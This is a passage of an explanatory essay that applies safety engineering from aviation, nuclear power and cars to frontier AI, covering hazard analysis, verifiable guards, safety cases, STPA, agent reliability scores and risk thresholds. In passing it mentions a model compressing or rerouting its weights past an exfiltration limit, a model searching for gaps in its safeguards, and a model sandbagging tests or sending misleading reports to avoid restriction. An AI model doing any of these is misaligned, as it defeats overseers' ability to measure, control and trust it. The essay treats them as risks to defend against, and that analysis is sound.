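Carmakers already combine parts in this way. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020), the car industry's safety standard allows two components built to a lower level to meet the strictest level together if they are properly independent. The standard sets the required level by rating how severe a hazard is, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver can control it. A company can therefore lower the requirement by restricting where a car drives or letting a person take over.

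Both measures could help with an AI system even if nobody knows its failure rate. The company can limit which tasks the system does and make sure that someone can stop it. But as Lohn notes of driving, people become less able to intervene as automation increases.

### Finding the hazards

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on the safety of critical software for decades, consider more systematically what AI developers could borrow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide the engineering of a system such as an autopilot into eight steps:

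1. Describe the environment in which the system will work.
2. State what the system must achieve there.
3. Look for hazards, the circumstances that could lead to harm.
4. Write safety requirements that limit those hazards.
5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it, and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Assemble the evidence into an argument that the system is safe.

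They say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the seventh step. Accidents happen when the requirements miss a hazard, and testing software against its requirements can't reveal that they are wrong. In the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight control software, for example, the requirements did not address the danger of a single faulty sensor.

The search for hazards is therefore among the most important parts of the process, and it doesn't depend on a measured failure rate. AI companies could adopt it now, but the search is harder for a general-purpose model, which has no single environment or use. The FAA avoids this problem by certifying whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, not software by itself. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI developers study representative applications in detail. Developers could also borrow the nuclear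 industry's design basis event, which is the worst credible event that a plant must withstand, such as the largest credible tsunami.

Hazard analysis is weakest when the system is better than the analysts at finding ways to cause harm. Unlike a tsunami, a capable system with the wrong goal might search for gaps in the safeguards against it. Developers can then reject a system that fails to handle a known hazard, but they can't conclude that a system is safe because it handles every hazard they thought of.

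### Guards around an untrusted model

The sixth and seventh steps are difficult for AI because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore propose surrounding the model with simpler components that engineers can verify. These guards check what the model does and block anything outside a region known to be safe. Reactor protection systems already work this way, monitoring a few quantities such as temperature, pressure and flow without a detailed model of the core.

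Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of such architectures in the corporate and national AI frameworks they examined. Those frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby compare this to having a fox guard a henhouse. They make an exception for the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and its formal guarantees, but object that it covers only three of the eight steps and omits the search for hazards.

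Some safeguards should work even on a model far more capable than its developers. For example, if a model's weights take up two terabytes and a simple device limits the data leaving its data centre to two gigabytes a day, copying the weights out would take 1,000 days. Nobody has to understand the model for the device to work, and greater intelligence wouldn't raise the limit, although the model might compress its weights or find a route that avoids the device.

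But a model can also do harm through the work it is supposed to deliver. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards for cases where checking a result is simpler than producing it. However, checking whether a long program contains a hidden weakness, or whether a business plan would gradually leave people with less control, might be as hard as writing it. If so, the guard would have to be about as capable as the model.

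A developer could use another AI system as the guard. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that such a monitor has the same kinds of reliability problem as the agent it supervises, so it might need a monitor of its own. Monitors built from fixed rules can offer formal guarantees but miss new kinds of failure. A simple guard is therefore best used to limit what a model can reach, such as networks, money or equipment, because the guard can enforce those limits without judging whether the model's ideas are good.

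### Arguments with no open doubts

The last of the eight steps produces a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a strict version that they call Assurance 2.0. Each claim in the argument should follow logically from the claims beneath it, and the conclusion should be indefeasible, meaning that nobody can conceive of new information that would change it. Reviewers attach their doubts, called defeaters, to particular claims, and the developer must refute each doubt or openly accept it as a remaining risk. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people who build a system tend to look for evidence that it is safe.

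The strongest arguments, in their view, come from a system's design. A civil nuclear reactor can't explode like an atomic bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This argument is more convincing than a calculation that a core with enough material would be very unlikely to form an explosive arrangement.

AI developers can attempt something similar by removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a review from April 2026, cites emerging evidence that this can keep models from learning complex scientific subjects, though it works less well against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. A model that knows almost nothing about pathogens would be little help to a bioterrorist. Deciding what to remove to prevent a model from taking control is much harder, because the skills it would use, such as planning, programming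 and persuasion, also make it useful.

One weakness in the definition of an indefeasible argument is that it depends on what people can conceive. A systematic search for defeaters might have found the mistake about lithium before the Castle Bravo test, since other physicists could have understood it. But a system more capable than all its reviewers may be able to exploit a flaw that none of them can imagine.

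Weak evidence is a more immediate problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that random tests and attempts to provoke bad behaviour give "very low confidence" when nobody understands how the system works. An honest safety case for a frontier model would therefore contain many unanswered doubts. It could still help a company decide not to deploy the model, or which doubts to investigate first. According to the review of open problems, safety cases become less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model, and might create a false sense of safety.

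### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson argues that traditional methods of safety analysis, such as fault trees and standard probability calculations, rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete. Most of these methods are 50 to 70 years old, according to her *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Engineers use them to look for parts that fail, but Leveson points out in the *STPA Handbook* that parts can also interact dangerously when none of them has failed.

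Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, such as a command to stop, they ask whether it could be dangerous to

- leave the action out,
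- take it when it isn't needed,
- take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- continue it for too long or stop it too soon.

Finally, they work out how each of these could happen and write rules to prevent it.

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's database and takes an action every ten seconds. When it begins deleting the wrong records, an alert goes out at once, but the engineer on duty needs five minutes to read it and send a stop command. The agent obeys the command immediately, but by then it has taken 30 more actions. The alert, the engineer and the stop command all worked as intended, but the company has lost its data. An analyst using STPA would notice that the command could come too late and might require the agent to get approval before deleting anything. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) predicts that problems of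 timing and duration will be especially hard to overcome, because AI systems can act so much faster than the people controlling them.

This method suits AI well in that it requires no failure probabilities. But without them, it can't show that a risk is below one in 100 million a year, the looser end of Russell's proposed limit for extinction. Two designs might satisfy every rule from the analysis and still differ greatly in risk.

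*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive rules for advanced AI. One rule requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy "at all times". If the safeguards fall short, the system must detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to what they can handle.

A model that its safeguards can't match already violates the first rule. To apply the second, developers must know what the model can do, but it might deliberately underperform in tests. The restrictions must also work on a model that the existing safeguards can't match. The method depends on accurate feedback too, and a model could give its controllers misleading reports to avoid restriction. Taken literally, the rules would forbid a company from deploying a model whose capabilities it can't measure, because the company couldn't show that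 its safeguards were strong enough.

### How reliable are current agents?

Developers can measure whether an agent is dependable in ordinary work, even if they can't measure the chance of a catastrophe. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton took four properties of dependable systems from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, and developed 12 measures of them. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents using these models were given 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench.

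| Property | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run every task five times | Agents that could do a task often failed when they repeated it |
| Robustness | Reword instructions, change data formats and make tools fail | Most agents coped with faulty tools and new formats, but some did much worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Ask agents how confident they are in their work | Newer models' confidence was closer to their success rates, but on GAIA they were little better at telling which tasks they had failed |
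| Limited severity | Use another model to find broken rules and rate the harm | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation |

Over these two years, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

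Consistency and accuracy measure different things. If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest gets a perfect consistency score of 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores only 0.04 over many runs. Both have the same accuracy, but a company could learn which jobs to give the first one. With only five runs per task, the measure overstates the consistency of erratic agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero.

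The researchers present these measures as a practical first step rather than a traditional failure rate, because they argue that AI agents don't yet have an agreed definition of failure, a known operational profile or stable operating conditions. For example, an agent might reach the right answer by unsafe means, or encounter websites and tools that its designers didn't consider. The researchers compare their approach to early software engineering, when people counted bugs before they had a theory of reliability.

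The safety score shows how much work remains before such measures could apply to a catastrophe. It is

1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of a violation),

with severity set at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. But the severity scale stops at 1, so deleting a company's database could count as much as ending human control over AI.

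The sample is also far too small to reveal rare failures. Five runs of 26 customer service tasks make 130 trials. If the trials were independent and an agent broke no rules in any of them, the rule of three would still only put its violation rate below about 2.3%. The study leaves out deliberate attacks, and the researchers warn that an agent could score well while pursuing goals its users don't want. The results are therefore most useful for deciding how much freedom to give an agent in jobs where mistakes are recoverable. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably otherwise may still help someone who checks its work, but it shouldn't be left to work alone.

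### What developers use in place of a failure rate

AI companies mostly make safety decisions using capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra precautions. For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can help a novice make a biological weapon. Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then deriving the thresholds from that limit. To do this, analysts trace the steps by which a model could lead to harm and estimate how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the limit.

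Suppose a government decides that a new model may raise the yearly chance of a major biological attack by no more than 1 in 10,000. If analysts expect 20 groups to attempt such an attack each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by at most

10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 5 × 10⁻⁶,

or five in a million. Experts would then have to judge what score on a biology test corresponds to that increase. They couldn't measure it directly, because even showing that a group's chance of success was below five in a million would take about 600,000 failed attempts. The number of groups is a guess as well. This is why Koessler and colleagues want limits on risk to inform decisions about capability thresholds without determining them.

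A limit set in advance prevents a company from deciding, after seeing its estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the agreement let them define these thresholds by capability. The same year, Koessler and colleagues found that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. When companies considered ways a model might cause a disaster, they mostly asked whether these were possible, not how likely they were.

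*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found in April 2026 that companies applied capability thresholds differently. Meta treated some as points at which it would stop development or withhold a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI linked them to particular safeguards. Companies also often left out a safety margin for errors in their tests or safeguards. An engineer who is unsure how much weight a bridge will carry makes it stronger than the calculation requires. The equivalent for AI would be to add safeguards well before a model reaches the dangerous level, in case the tests underestimate its capabilities.

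Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model, a competitor's model or the world without AI. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. But a baseline that moves with each release can hide a large increase in risk. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the 25th could be almost 11 times as risky as the original baseline.

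*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, found that government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, and companies then have to show that they meet it. When it was written, AI safety relied mainly on companies governing themselves.

The American nuclear regulator limits the yearly chance of core damage to 1 in 10,000 per reactor and the yearly chance of a large radiation release to 1 in a million. To meet the second limit, a reactor that only just met the first would need other protections that prevent a large release in at least 99% of core-damage accidents. A regulator could similarly set one limit on the chance of a model escaping its developer's control and a stricter one on the chance of a catastrophe that follows. Engineers can study how a reactor's containment building would behave in an accident, but nobody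 has comparable evidence about how often people would contain an escaped AI system.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to the methods of older industries. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, developers who follow the code must estimate risks, compare them with acceptance criteria set in advance, and include a safety margin. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model's abilities, tests that understate those abilities, and safeguards that people get around.

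The code lets a developer give the estimate in numbers, such as a range of probabilities and the expected damage in euros, or in words, such as a "moderate" risk or an unlikely harm with a high impact. Words may be more honest than a precise figure that nobody can support. But a regulator who reads that a catastrophe is unlikely can't tell whether the developer means one chance in 20 or one in a million.
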